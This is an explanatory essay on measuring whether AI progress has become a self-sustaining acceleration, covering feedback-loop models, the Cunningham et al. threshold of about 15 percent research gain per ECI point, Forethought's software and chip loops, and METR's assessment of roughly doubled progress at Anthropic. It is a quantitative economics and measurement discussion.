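# Telling in real time whether AI progress has become self-sustaining

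## What it means for AI progress to be self-sustaining

AI systems now help build their successors by writing code for new models and running experiments that improve existing ones. Better AI could therefore speed up the research that produces still better AI. But companies also put more chips, researchers and money into the field every year, and these would improve capabilities even if AI didn't help with the research. AI progress is undergoing a self-sustaining acceleration when its growth rate would keep rising even if those outside contributions stopped growing. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical essay on the subject, such an acceleration could outpace safety research and leave society little chance to learn from moderately powerful systems before much more powerful ones arrived.

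AI progress is self-sustaining if it would continue with outside inputs, such as researchers and chips, held fixed. Two AI industries could improve their models along the same curve and differ in this respect. In the first, the number of researchers and chips triples every year, and AI contributes nothing to the research. In the second, staff and chips have been constant for years, and AI makes the improvements. Extending the curve gives the same forecast for both, but the forecast will be badly wrong for the first industry, where progress will slow once there is too little money to keep adding researchers and chips.

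Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use this test to define a self-sustaining acceleration as one in which AI systems are enough to speed up progress in AI capabilities, without any growth in human labour, training compute (the computing power that goes into training a model) or other outside inputs. They prefer this term to the better-known "recursive self-improvement", or RSI, because some writers apply RSI to any technology that contributes to its own improvement, and others only to a technology that has fully automated the process. No company is likely to stop buying chips just to run the test, so people have to infer its result from other evidence.

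### A worked example

Algorithmic efficiency, A, measures how little training compute developers need to reach a given level of capability, so A doubles when the compute they need halves. Suppose A starts at 1 and triples every year. Tripling is a reasonable middle value among real estimates. Cunningham and colleagues cite figures from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year, depending on model scale and which stages of training the estimate covers, and Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates about sixfold.

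Now freeze every outside input. What follows depends on how strongly the speed of new improvements responds to the level already reached. Economists call a response of this kind an elasticity: the percentage change in an output caused by a one percent change in one input. The elasticity that matters here is the loop strength, r. If A is one percent higher, new improvements arrive r percent faster. The usual equation is

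dA/dt = k × A^r

where dA/dt is the speed at which A rises and k is a constant that sets the pace at the start. For a pace that would triple A in a year, k is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. Every case below starts from that same pace, with time t in years since the freeze.

| Source of progress | Equation after the freeze | Solution | A after 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
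| Outside inputs only (r = 0) | dA/dt = k | A = 1 + kt | 2.1 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| AI labour grows in step with A (r = 1) | dA/dt = k × A | A = 3^t | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| Improvements more than keep step (r = 1.2) | dA/dt = k × A^1.2 | A = (1 − 0.2kt)^(−5) | 3.5 | 18 | 217 |

With a loop strength of zero, A had been tripling only because the inputs were tripling. Once the inputs stop growing, the same people and machines add 1.1 to A every year. That is a smaller percentage of A each year, so A's growth rate falls from 110 percent in the first year to 34 percent in the third.

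At a loop strength of one, AI labour makes up for the missing growth in inputs. If models become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as much AI labour, which goes into the next round of improvements. A keeps tripling without new chips or staff. Growth sustains itself but does not accelerate. Cunningham and colleagues describe this case as a knife-edge because any departure from exactly one makes growth slow down or speed up.

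At a strength of 1.2, each tripling of A takes less time than the one before. The first takes about eleven months, the second about nine and the third about seven. After roughly 4.5 years, the bracket in the solution reaches zero and the formula gives an infinite A. By the third year, A is much larger at a strength of 1.2 than at a strength of 1, but after twelve months the difference is only about 15 percent, far less than the disagreement among published estimates of how fast A grows.

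The infinity is a property of the equation, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* doubts that anyone working in the field expects it to happen. One obstacle is the time each pass through the loop takes. If training a new model always takes three months, only a finite number of models can be trained in sequence before any given date, so A stays finite on that date however large each improvement is. For A to reach infinity in finite time, the time per pass would have to shrink towards zero. The essay also notes that some growth accelerates forever without reaching infinity at any date. For instance, if dA/dt equals A × log(A), A grows as a double exponential. Cunningham and colleagues therefore reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. Self-sustaining acceleration is a much weaker condition.

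The strength of a real loop can also change over time. Suppose that training consists of two processes that each use half the compute, and that AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if AI reduces the compute for that process to zero, total compute falls only by half, so A doubles once. Progress then stalls until AI gets better at improving the other process. Some components are also near their limits. If the low-level code that runs on the chips already achieves 50 percent of what is possible, it can double only once more. Shortages of human judgment, compute for experiments or good data could also weaken the loop. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth to come in spurts, and a strength of 1.2 this year would not guarantee 1.2 next year. The loop can also strengthen, and they see ample evidence that AI's contribution to research has been growing recently.

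### Feedback, automation and speed-up

People often confuse four claims: that a feedback loop exists, that AI has fully automated AI research, that growth has sped up, and that growth has become self-sustaining. Any of the first three can be true without growth being self-sustaining.

Few people dispute that AI progress has a feedback loop, in which better AI helps to produce still better AI. Cunningham and colleagues note that most technologies arguably have something similar. The loop's strength is what matters. If r is 0.5 in the same example, A reaches 2.4, 4.4 and 7.0 after one, two and three years. This is clearly more progress than with no loop, but the growth rate falls every year. Cunningham and colleagues cite studies of industries from agriculture to semiconductors that found a strength well below one. Steady growth in those industries has taken an ever larger research effort.

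Full automation seems a surer sign, and the classic argument for an intelligence explosion depends on it. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human being at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and Good thought that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. He concluded that "the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make," as quoted in Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025).

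Good gave a reason to expect a loop, but not to expect its strength to exceed one. Each machine in his sequence is a better designer than the last, but the next design may also be harder to find. If the difficulty rises faster than the ability, even a fully automated laboratory will slow down. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, likewise says that automating a loop gives an initial speed-up, which fades if the loop is too weak. Under the fixed-input definition, the strength could also exceed one without full automation. A constant staff of human researchers could remain while AI did enough of the other work, at least until the humans became the bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues call AI research automatable once AI can make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers at equal cost, but they add that regulation or slow adoption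 could keep people employed in it after that point.

A new method can speed up AI progress once without any feedback loop to sustain it. Such a speed-up is the change most easily mistaken for self-sustaining progress, because it shows on a chart. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found that frontier models improved by about 8 points a year on its capabilities index before April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards. The change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and with a stronger focus on reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward.

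Even a speed-up that comes from AI may not sustain itself. Suppose that AI tools double the pace of research overnight, so that k in the equation becomes 2k, and that outside inputs then stay fixed. With a loop strength of 0.5, the growth rate doubles at first but falls as A rises, returning to its old value when A reaches 4, about eleven months later. With a strength of exactly one, the gain is permanent and A grows ninefold a year instead of threefold, but the growth rate does not double again. It keeps rising only if the strength exceeds one. Someone who observes a single doubling of speed therefore learns a lot about k but rather little about r. This applies to the most striking measurement so far. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express reports that the evaluation group METR found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about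 twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of AI, while human researchers remained in control.

### What counts as outside

The test holds fixed everything the loop does not produce, and what that includes depends on how the loop is defined. Chips are hard to classify because a company like Anthropic can buy more of them with revenue from its Claude models. If the loop is only a lab improving its own software, those chips come from outside it and the test holds their number fixed. But better AI earned the money that paid for them, so they are part of the loop when it covers the whole economy, and the test then lets their number grow.

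In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) estimates that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised eightfold rate in 2026 up to the time of writing. Todd notes that more revenue means more money for compute. Cunningham and colleagues include this route in their fuller model, where economic output can mean either a country's GDP or a single AI firm's revenue. They consider it self-evident that the loop already operates at the level of the firm. The same year of data could therefore pass the test for the economy but fail it for software, so a verdict can't be checked unless its boundary is specified.

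Economists have faced this problem in explaining the history of human economic growth. In Charles Jones's 1995 model, ideas become harder to find, so a constant population cannot sustain even exponential growth in technology. Jones argued that technology had also allowed the population to grow, and that the extra people produced the extra ideas. Growth in the model therefore fades if population is held fixed, but not if population is treated as a product of technology.

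Forethought distinguishes three feedback loops, each of which requires automating more than the last. In the software loop, AI makes improvements that need no new hardware, such as better training algorithms, better training data and better enhancements added after the main training. In the chip-technology loop, AI takes over the design and research work of companies such as NVIDIA, TSMC and ASML, which yields better chips from the same number of factories. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots do everything from mining the raw materials to building and running the factories, which yields more chips.

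| Loop | Main delay in one trip round | Forethought's chance that the loop accelerates by itself | Room for growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new leading model | About 50% | About 12 factors of ten |
| Chip technology | Many months to fit the new technology into factories and make the chips | About 65% | About 6 factors of ten |
| Chip production | Years to build new factories | About 80% | About 5 factors of ten, using energy captured on Earth |

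Effective compute here means computing power multiplied by how efficiently software uses it. The numbers are judgments Forethought made in March 2025, not measurements, and it calls them very rough. It set aside human obstacles such as regulation and conflict, and assumed that AI had already automated all the work in the loop.

The slowest loop is the most likely to accelerate. Twice as many robots can build roughly twice as many robots, as long as materials hold out, and any improvement in the robots then raises the loop's strength above one. The software loop may not accelerate, because it depends on new ideas, which can become harder to find. Including the hardware loops therefore makes self-sustaining acceleration more likely but slower to start. Forethought puts the chance at about 75 percent for software and chip technology together and at about 90 percent for all three loops. Even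 if the software loop is too weak by itself, the wider loops could still make progress self-sustaining later.

### The curves that people watch

Algorithmic efficiency is convenient to use in equations, but it is hard for outsiders to measure because they need to know how much compute went into each model. Cunningham and colleagues warn that compute estimates are uncertain for models released since 2024. Efficiency could also accelerate without capabilities accelerating, for example if capabilities reached a ceiling. Public discussion therefore relies mostly on two measures of capability.

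Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) combines many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, into one scale. It estimates how hard each benchmark is from the results of models that have taken several of them, and gives each model a single score. Globaia, a site that republishes the data, explains that Epoch set the scale arbitrarily, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the difference between two models' scores is meaningful. The ECI therefore can't be used to say that one model is ten percent more capable than another.

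According to Epoch AI, the best score rose in a straight line by 14 points a year after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra later reached 166 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that by 11 November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, above the earlier trend for reasoning models. Growth of 14 points a year from GPT-5's 150 in August 2025 would have given about 168 by that date. A single score above the trend is weak evidence of a lasting change and does not show the cause.

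The other measure is the time horizon, which Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the time a skilled human needs to complete tasks at which the model has a 50 percent chance of success. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR has professionals attempt most of the tasks, averages the times of those who succeed, and runs the model on the same tasks, normally six times each. It then fits a curve for how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. GPT-5's time horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. The measure reflects how hard a task the model can manage, not how long it can work unattended. When AI agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people.

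The tasks came mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer could check whether they had been completed successfully. By May 2026 the best models could complete nearly all of them, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November it published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that they are also "getting harder to measure". The new suite has much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), from Newsroom America, reports that the length of task models could manage had doubled every four months on the original chart, and that some capabilities still grow exponentially on the new one. Models did worse on work that called for judgment. When METR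 asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. That weakness matters for the loop because choosing what to investigate is part of research.

Meanwhile, the outside inputs have been growing fast. Bogaart and colleagues report that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate of about 3.3-fold a year for chips overall. Neither figure measures the growth of training compute alone, because companies also use their chips to run experiments and serve customers. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that OpenAI used only a tenth of its research compute in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments and other development work. Staff at the frontier laboratories grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. Both capability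 curves come from years in which companies were buying more chips and hiring more people, so neither curve alone can show what would have happened without those increases.

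## The view that the strength of the feedback loop must be measured

One way around this problem is to measure the feedback loop itself instead of relying on capability curves. Cunningham and colleagues want researchers to estimate the loop's strength, track it over time and project when it might exceed 1. They call this "arguably the most important empirical exercise" for judging whether a self-sustaining acceleration will occur. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) derives the same kind of condition for a whole economy. Cunningham and colleagues build on that work, and Basil Halperin is an author of both papers, so the papers' agreement is not independent evidence.

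Supporters of this view argue that the speed of progress indicates little about the strength of the loop. A laboratory that doubles its throughput gains capability twice as fast, but it also uses up the easy ideas twice as fast, so the balance between the two doesn't change. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches this result in a separate model with a closely related threshold of one. It concludes that rapid growth in capability is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of a self-sustaining loop.

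### From human research to a loop through AI

The derivation starts from Charles Jones's 1995 model, in which people do all the research:

dA/dt = L^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, as before, and L is the quantity of research labour. One percent more labour makes improvements arrive λ percent faster, and λ can be below one because some work is duplicated. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. For example, once researchers had learned to remove duplicate text from training data scraped from the web, nobody could make that gain again. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives this example and another, the discovery of a better balance between model size and training data.

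With L fixed, the loop strength r is the exponent on A, which is 1 − β. It exceeds one only if β is negative, which means that each discovery on balance makes the next one easier. Cunningham and colleagues cite studies of software and AI algorithms that found that this effect alone gives a strength below one. Progress by a constant human staff therefore slows.

Now let AI contribute. More efficient algorithms produce more capable models from the same training compute, and more capable models help to find better algorithms. Suppose one percent more efficiency raises capability by c percent, and one percent more capability makes improvements arrive d percent faster. One percent more efficiency then speeds up improvements by c × d percent through AI. The strength of a chain is the product of its links, and separate chains add together, so the total is

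r = (1 − β) + c × d

For r to exceed one, c × d must exceed β. AI can meet this condition by adding research capacity faster than ideas get harder to find, even if it doesn't make ideas easier to find.

The quantity d is difficult to estimate directly, because no long history of AI doing research exists. Cunningham and colleagues get round this by combining human researchers, AI labour and experimental compute into a single quantity, research effort. If one percent more capability raises research effort by e percent, and one percent more research effort speeds up improvements by λ percent, then d is e × λ. Putting this into the condition and dividing by β gives

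(λ/β) × e × c > 1

The first term, λ/β, is the return to research, or the growth in algorithmic efficiency per unit of growth in research effort. The second is the response of research effort to capability, and the third is the response of capability to algorithmic efficiency. The formula assumes that β is positive, since otherwise human research would sustain itself without help from AI. It also assumes that extra effort has the same effect on discovery whether it comes from people, chips or AI. The second assumption lets the economists use decades of human research to predict the results of AI research.

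The product and r can have different values, but they rise above 1 at the same point. If λ and β are both 0.5 and e × c is 0.8, the product is 0.8 and r is 0.9. Both are below 1, so growth fades.

### How to measure each term

When efficiency grows at a constant rate, we can calculate the return to research, λ/β, from two growth rates without knowing λ or β separately. Dividing the equation for dA/dt by A shows that efficiency, A, grows at a rate proportional to R^λ × A^(−β), where R is research effort. That rate stays constant only if rising effort exactly offsets the rising difficulty of ideas, which requires λ times the growth rate of R to equal β times the growth rate of A. During such a period, which economists call a balanced growth path, λ/β equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort.

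Measuring the growth of research effort requires combining researchers and chips into a single measure. Cunningham and colleagues average the growth rates of the inputs, weighting each by its share of spending. They reason that a laboratory trying to get the most from its budget will shift money between inputs until the last dollar spent on each adds equally to research effort. An input's share of spending then equals the percentage rise in research effort from one percent more of that input. If laboratories misjudge what their inputs are worth, the shares still reflect what managers believe they are worth. A second method subtracts the growth of input prices from the growth of total research spending, but no ready-made price index suits AI research, because compute gets cheaper quickly and wages do not.

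The economists use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to estimate how much capability rises with algorithmic efficiency. They define capability as the exponential of the index, so each added point counts as the same percentage rise. They also assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency helps a model as much as doubling its training compute, so they use the slope of ECI scores against the natural logarithm of training compute, which is about 6.5 points per unit. At that slope, doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points and tripling it adds about 7.

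A rough check supports that figure, at least for recent years. Cunningham and colleagues report that training compute grows four- to fivefold a year. Combined with a yearly tripling of efficiency, this would add 16 to 18 ECI points a year, not far above the 14 or 15 Epoch AI has measured since 2024. But it is about twice the 8 points a year Epoch AI measured before then, so the slope or the growth of efficiency may have been less steady than the calculation assumes.

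The response of research effort to capability is the hardest to measure. It can be estimated directly by studying how much a better model speeds up research from beginning to end. It can also be estimated indirectly by multiplying the share of research spending that goes on running AI models by the percentage gain in useful AI labour from one more ECI point with the same computing power. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025) instead breaks the response down into the share of research tasks that AI performs, its productivity at those tasks and the strength of bottlenecks.

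### The 15 percent threshold

Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency triples every year. Staff at the frontier laboratories and the stock of chips have also roughly tripled each year, so any weighted average of the two has as well. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of these inputs gives a return to research of about 1. With 6.5 for the last term, the middle term must exceed 1/6.5, or 0.154, which means that each extra ECI point has to raise research effort by about 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15 percent more productive.

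With a return of 1, research effort has to double each time efficiency doubles, or growth slows. Each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 ECI points. If that gain in capability is enough to double research effort, the loop can sustain growth without any other increase in effort.

To see whether AI has been doing this, the economists compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. The two models are 16 points apart. At the time of that release, studies had not established that AI raised engineers' productivity. Anthropic's engineers later reported a fourfold uplift in a survey published in the system card (the technical report released with a model) for Claude Mythos Preview. Dividing the natural logarithm of 4 (1.39) by 16 gives 0.087, or about 9 percent per point. At that pace, effort doubles every 8 points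 instead of every 4.5. The product of the three terms is 0.56, so Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop has been too weak to sustain an acceleration.

The arithmetic is right, with a small inconsistency in the rounding. A logarithmic rise of 0.154 is an increase of 16.6 percent and one of 0.087 is an increase of 9.1 percent, so the gap is slightly wider than the one between the published 15 and 9 percent. The return to research matters far more, and the table shows how the threshold changes with it. The percentages per point are in logarithmic terms, as in the paper.

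| Return to research | Rise in research effort needed per ECI point | Points within which effort must double | Rise needed over 16 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 22% | 3.2 | 34-fold |
| 1 | 15% | 4.5 | 12-fold |
| 1.5 | 10% | 6.8 | 5-fold |

A fourfold rise over 16 points falls short in every row and would be enough only with a return of about 1.8. Some published estimates of algorithmic progress imply a return near or above that level. If efficiency grows sixfold a year while research effort triples, the return is 1.6 and the product is 0.92. If efficiency grows tenfold, the highest figure that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the return is 2.1 and the product is 1.18. So if the fourfold uplift is also a fair measure of research effort, the finding that AI progress is below the threshold depends heavily on the assumption of a tripling.

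### Why staff output is not research effort

The fourfold figure probably overstates how much AI increases research effort. Cunningham and colleagues consider it very likely too high even for the engineers' own work. They add that research effort should rise by less than staff output, because human labour is only one input to research. If AI makes every engineer four times as productive but the laboratory has no more chips for experiments, many of the extra ideas will have to wait to be tested.

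Spending shares give a rough sense of the difference. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. By their weighting method, a fourfold rise in staff output raises research effort by the cube root of 4, or about 1.6-fold. Spread over 16 ECI points, that increase is 3 percent per point, which lowers the product of the three terms from 0.56 to 0.19. Even tenfold annual growth in efficiency would raise the product only to about 0.4.

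The gap is even wider when output is measured by the amount of code. Anthropic reported that each contributor merged eight times as much code per day as before AI. Thomas Kwa, in a note for METR (2026), calculates that if coding took half of a researcher's time, this increase would mean 2.8 times as much research output per person. If salaries were a third of costs, research effort would rise by only about 40 percent. In a METR (2026) survey, technical workers likewise reported a median threefold change in speed, but only a 1.4- to twofold change in the value of their work.

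The correction could be too large. A better model may also choose more informative experiments, which makes the same chips more productive, and a survey about people's own output would miss that gain. The one-third share is also an estimate from 2024, before laboratories spent much on AI agents. The condition requires a true doubling of total research output within about 4.5 ECI points, and no laboratory has published such a measurement.

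### When AI also pays for the chips

The condition so far holds compute and data fixed. Cunningham and colleagues add two channels to the original loop, both funded by the extra economic output that more capable AI produces. The first is spending on training compute and data, which raises capability directly. The second is spending on AI researchers and computing power for experiments, which improves algorithms. Acceleration is self-sustaining if the original product and the strengths of these two channels add up to more than one.

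With several stocks growing at once, a single elasticity no longer describes the loop. The economists instead write a table, or matrix, showing how much faster each stock accumulates when any one of them is one percent larger. The matrix's dominant eigenvalue is the loop strength of the whole network when the stocks rise in the proportions that the loops tend to produce. For example, suppose one percent more of either algorithmic efficiency or chips makes that same stock accumulate 0.6 percent faster and the other 0.5 percent faster. Neither loop would sustain itself alone, since 0.6 is below one. But raising both stocks by one percent makes both accumulate 1.1 percent faster, so the dominant eigenvalue is 1.1 and their growth rates rise.

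*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, uses this condition to study how much work AI must take over before economic growth becomes explosive, meaning faster than exponential. In the paper's basic model, the answer depends on labour's share of the economy, how quickly ideas get harder to find in each field of technology, and the share of tasks that AI performs in each sector. The paper puts the threshold at 13 percent of tasks if AI automates every sector equally. Automating 8 percent would double the long-run growth rate without making it explosive. Automating a task in hardware research has about ten times the effect of automating one in the production of final goods, because returns in hardware have diminished more slowly. In one simulation, where AI performs all software research and 5 percent of the work elsewhere, output becomes infinite within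 six years.

These low thresholds come from a model in which tasks that only people can do never hold back the rest. The economists consider such bottlenecks important but argue that automating new tasks fast enough could offset them. They also note that an economy just above the threshold might take many decades to show explosive growth. One of the four, Anton Korinek, now works at the Anthropic Institute but did this research at the University of Virginia.

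Cunningham and colleagues leave the calibration of their wider condition to future work, but their formula allows a rough estimate. With the original loop at 0.56, the two economic channels must supply the missing 0.44. If compute makes up two-thirds of research spending, and data is left out, each ECI point would have to raise output by about 4 percent. At 14 points a year, GDP would have to grow by about 75 percent annually, which no economy approaches. But Cunningham and colleagues cite revenue growth of about threefold a year for AI companies, or about 8 percent per ECI point. If better models caused even half of that growth, a single company might already meet the condition.

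This estimate for companies is fragile. It starts from the generous fourfold uplift and assumes that spending on chips follows revenue, but investors still finance most of the laboratories' spending. A company can also grow faster than its customers, which an economy cannot do.

### Three weaknesses in the estimate

The average of 9 percent per point could hide a recent rise. Suppose that an extra ECI point added nothing to research effort in February 2025, and that its effect grew linearly over the next 16 points. To produce a fourfold gain, the effect would have to reach 17 percent by the end. The average would still be 9 percent, but the loop would have crossed the 15 percent threshold about two points before the end. Cunningham and colleagues observe that moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research much more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration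 in the near future. Comparing each model with its predecessor would be more informative than a two-year average, although a difference of one ECI point is small and hard to detect.

Even if the loop's strength has recently been above the threshold, it also might not stay there. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, whether acceleration lasts depends on the strength the loop approaches in the long run, which depends on the slower of two processes: the growth of effective compute and the easing of the limit set by tasks that only people can do.

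The return to research has a different problem. Its formula is valid only while efficiency grows at a steady rate, so it fails during an acceleration. Suppose the true return is 1 and both efficiency and research effort triple each year, and then AI agents make effort grow ninefold a year. Efficiency takes time to respond, so at first it still triples. Dividing efficiency's growth rate by effort's now gives 0.5, which makes the feedback loop look weaker just when research effort has started growing faster.

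This may already be happening. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues left that growth out of their calibration because they thought AI labour was probably still a small part of research spending. Even if its share were only 5 percent, a hundredfold increase would cut the measured return from 1 to about 0.7, assuming that efficiency kept growing at its old pace. A reasonable precaution is to estimate the return from the steady years before 2025 and look for changes in how research effort responds to capability. The economists list measurement when growth is not steady among their next tasks.

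The most serious weakness is that the middle term has hardly any evidence behind it, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. In a note for METR (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham describe the calibration as "very loose and meant to be a first draft" and hope to keep improving the model.

The indirect method narrows the possibilities a little. Estimates from 2023 imply that a gain of one ECI point is equivalent to 15 to 30 percent more AI labour. If the figure is 30 percent, AI labour would have to make up just over half of research spending before its effect reached 15 percent per point. If it is 15 percent, even a laboratory that spent its whole budget on AI labour would fall slightly short of that. These estimates are old and combine two studies that used different tasks and models, but they suggest that the share of research spending that goes to AI labour is worth tracking.

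Cheaper AI labour would lower the required share of spending. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues add a second loop, in which AI finds ways to run models more efficiently, so that the same chips support more AI researchers. This loop can push the total above one even when the first is too weak. If efficiency in running models improved as quickly as efficiency in training them, the required share would fall to between a third and a half. So far the second loop looks weak. METR gave AI agents increasing budgets to speed up the training of a small language model, NanoGPT. Their progress levelled off at a few thousand dollars per run, while spending on human labour kept producing gains.

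The last term, 6.5, is better measured but assumes that better algorithms and more training compute are interchangeable. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that many algorithmic improvements help mostly in large training runs. In the extreme case, new algorithms would stop helping until the laboratory bought more chips, so the loop would stall at fixed compute however fast AI produced ideas. The authors reply that researchers may have found such algorithms because they expected ever larger training runs, and that a laboratory with fixed compute would search for different ones.

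### The data that laboratories could publish

AI companies hold most of the information needed to fill these gaps, so Cunningham and colleagues end their survey of the evidence by requesting measures that they think the companies could feasibly share.

| Data requested | What it would help to measure | What exists now |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of models released since 2024 | Growth of algorithmic efficiency | Estimates from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year |
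| Staff numbers, separating researchers from engineers and by seniority | Growth of research effort | Total headcount, growing two- to threefold a year |
| Spending on experimental compute, by field and over time | Growth of research effort | Estimates of how some laboratories divide their compute |
| Spending on AI labour for research, by field and over time | Growth of research effort and its response to capability | Almost nothing |
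| Total research spending, with a matching price index | Growth of research effort | Compute spending at several laboratories, without a series over time |
| Randomised trials of the gain from a more capable model | Response of research effort to capability | Staff surveys and counts of code |
| Results of autonomous AI on real model-training problems | Response of research effort to capability | Benchmarks, with mixed results |
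| Algorithmic efficiency at several scales of training | Response of capability to efficiency | The slope of ECI scores against training compute |

They prioritize the growth of algorithmic efficiency inside laboratories, the division of research spending among inputs, and direct measures of AI's contribution, such as its share of technical advances. For the wider economic loops, they also ask for figures on data spending, more frequent revenue figures, and evidence on how capability affects the cost of raising money.

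The best way to learn whether chips limit research would be to give teams random amounts of labour and compute. This would be expensive, though using AI labour in place of human labour would reduce the cost. As a cheap alternative, a laboratory could ask its research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. If doubling either alone would achieve little but doubling both would achieve a lot, then AI labour without more chips would add little to research effort.

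Whitfill and Cunningham acknowledge that laboratories released a lot of useful data in the first half of 2026, though much less than they could have. The September edition of the paper puts the threshold at 15 percent per ECI point and estimates the actual return at about 9 percent, but calls the calibration very rough. METR's *Notes*, a running list of its informal research updates, had no newer calibration as of 22 November 2026.

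## The view that measured acceleration, traced to its cause, is the sign

METR and Anthropic first look for a change in the growth rate of capability, then ask what caused it. They don't have to estimate how much each extra index point speeds up research, for which hardly any data exist. Instead, they identify the cause by elimination. Compute and staff have grown at a fairly steady pace for years while ideas have become harder to find, and the result has been fairly steady progress. If progress speeds up while compute and staff keep growing at their old pace, either researchers have been unusually lucky or some other input has grown faster, and AI labour is the obvious candidate.

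A rise in the speed of AI progress needs an explanation, although economists who want to measure the loop directly are right that a high speed reveals little about its strength. METR's staff reasoned this way about acceleration in their report on Anthropic, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German. They thought a clear acceleration would be surprising because returns diminish and progress depends on scaling up compute, so it would probably take a remarkable increase in some other input.

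### Eleven weeks with Anthropic's data

The fullest attempt to apply the method is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR's staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR accepted no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis.

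*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR's list of what it saw. Anthropic shared benchmark scores for unreleased models, the compute it used for different kinds of training, past gains in algorithmic efficiency, headcount, and spending on AI agents over time. METR also saw staff surveys, counts of code, and documents on research AI had done autonomously. It held about 15 interviews with key staff, which covered a broad range of topics but not the most sensitive ones. Anthropic withheld information in a small number of cases. METR did not try the unreleased models itself, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that it did not ask to.

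METR sent Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose where they depended on redacted material.

Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. A true speedup closer to 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They thought AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration, and they were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. They saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, training compute, experimental compute or data would block further progress within 12 months. But they had little confidence in their view of these bottlenecks,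 because it had changed several times as they learned more.

### Computing the slope ratio

The main published evidence for the doubling is a ratio of two slopes on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. A straight line fitted to the earlier models' scores and dates gives the old pace in points per year, a second line fitted to the later models gives the new pace, and the acceleration is the new pace divided by the old. METR dated the change to October 2025 and estimated a ratio of 1.9, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as finding as much progress on this measure in the past year as in the two years before it.

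In its account of Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic put its earlier pace at about 13.6 points a year, from a line through eight models ending with Claude Opus 4.6. That baseline runs a few months later than METR's, but as a rough guide, a pace 1.9 times as fast would be about 26 points a year, or 12 more than the old trend.

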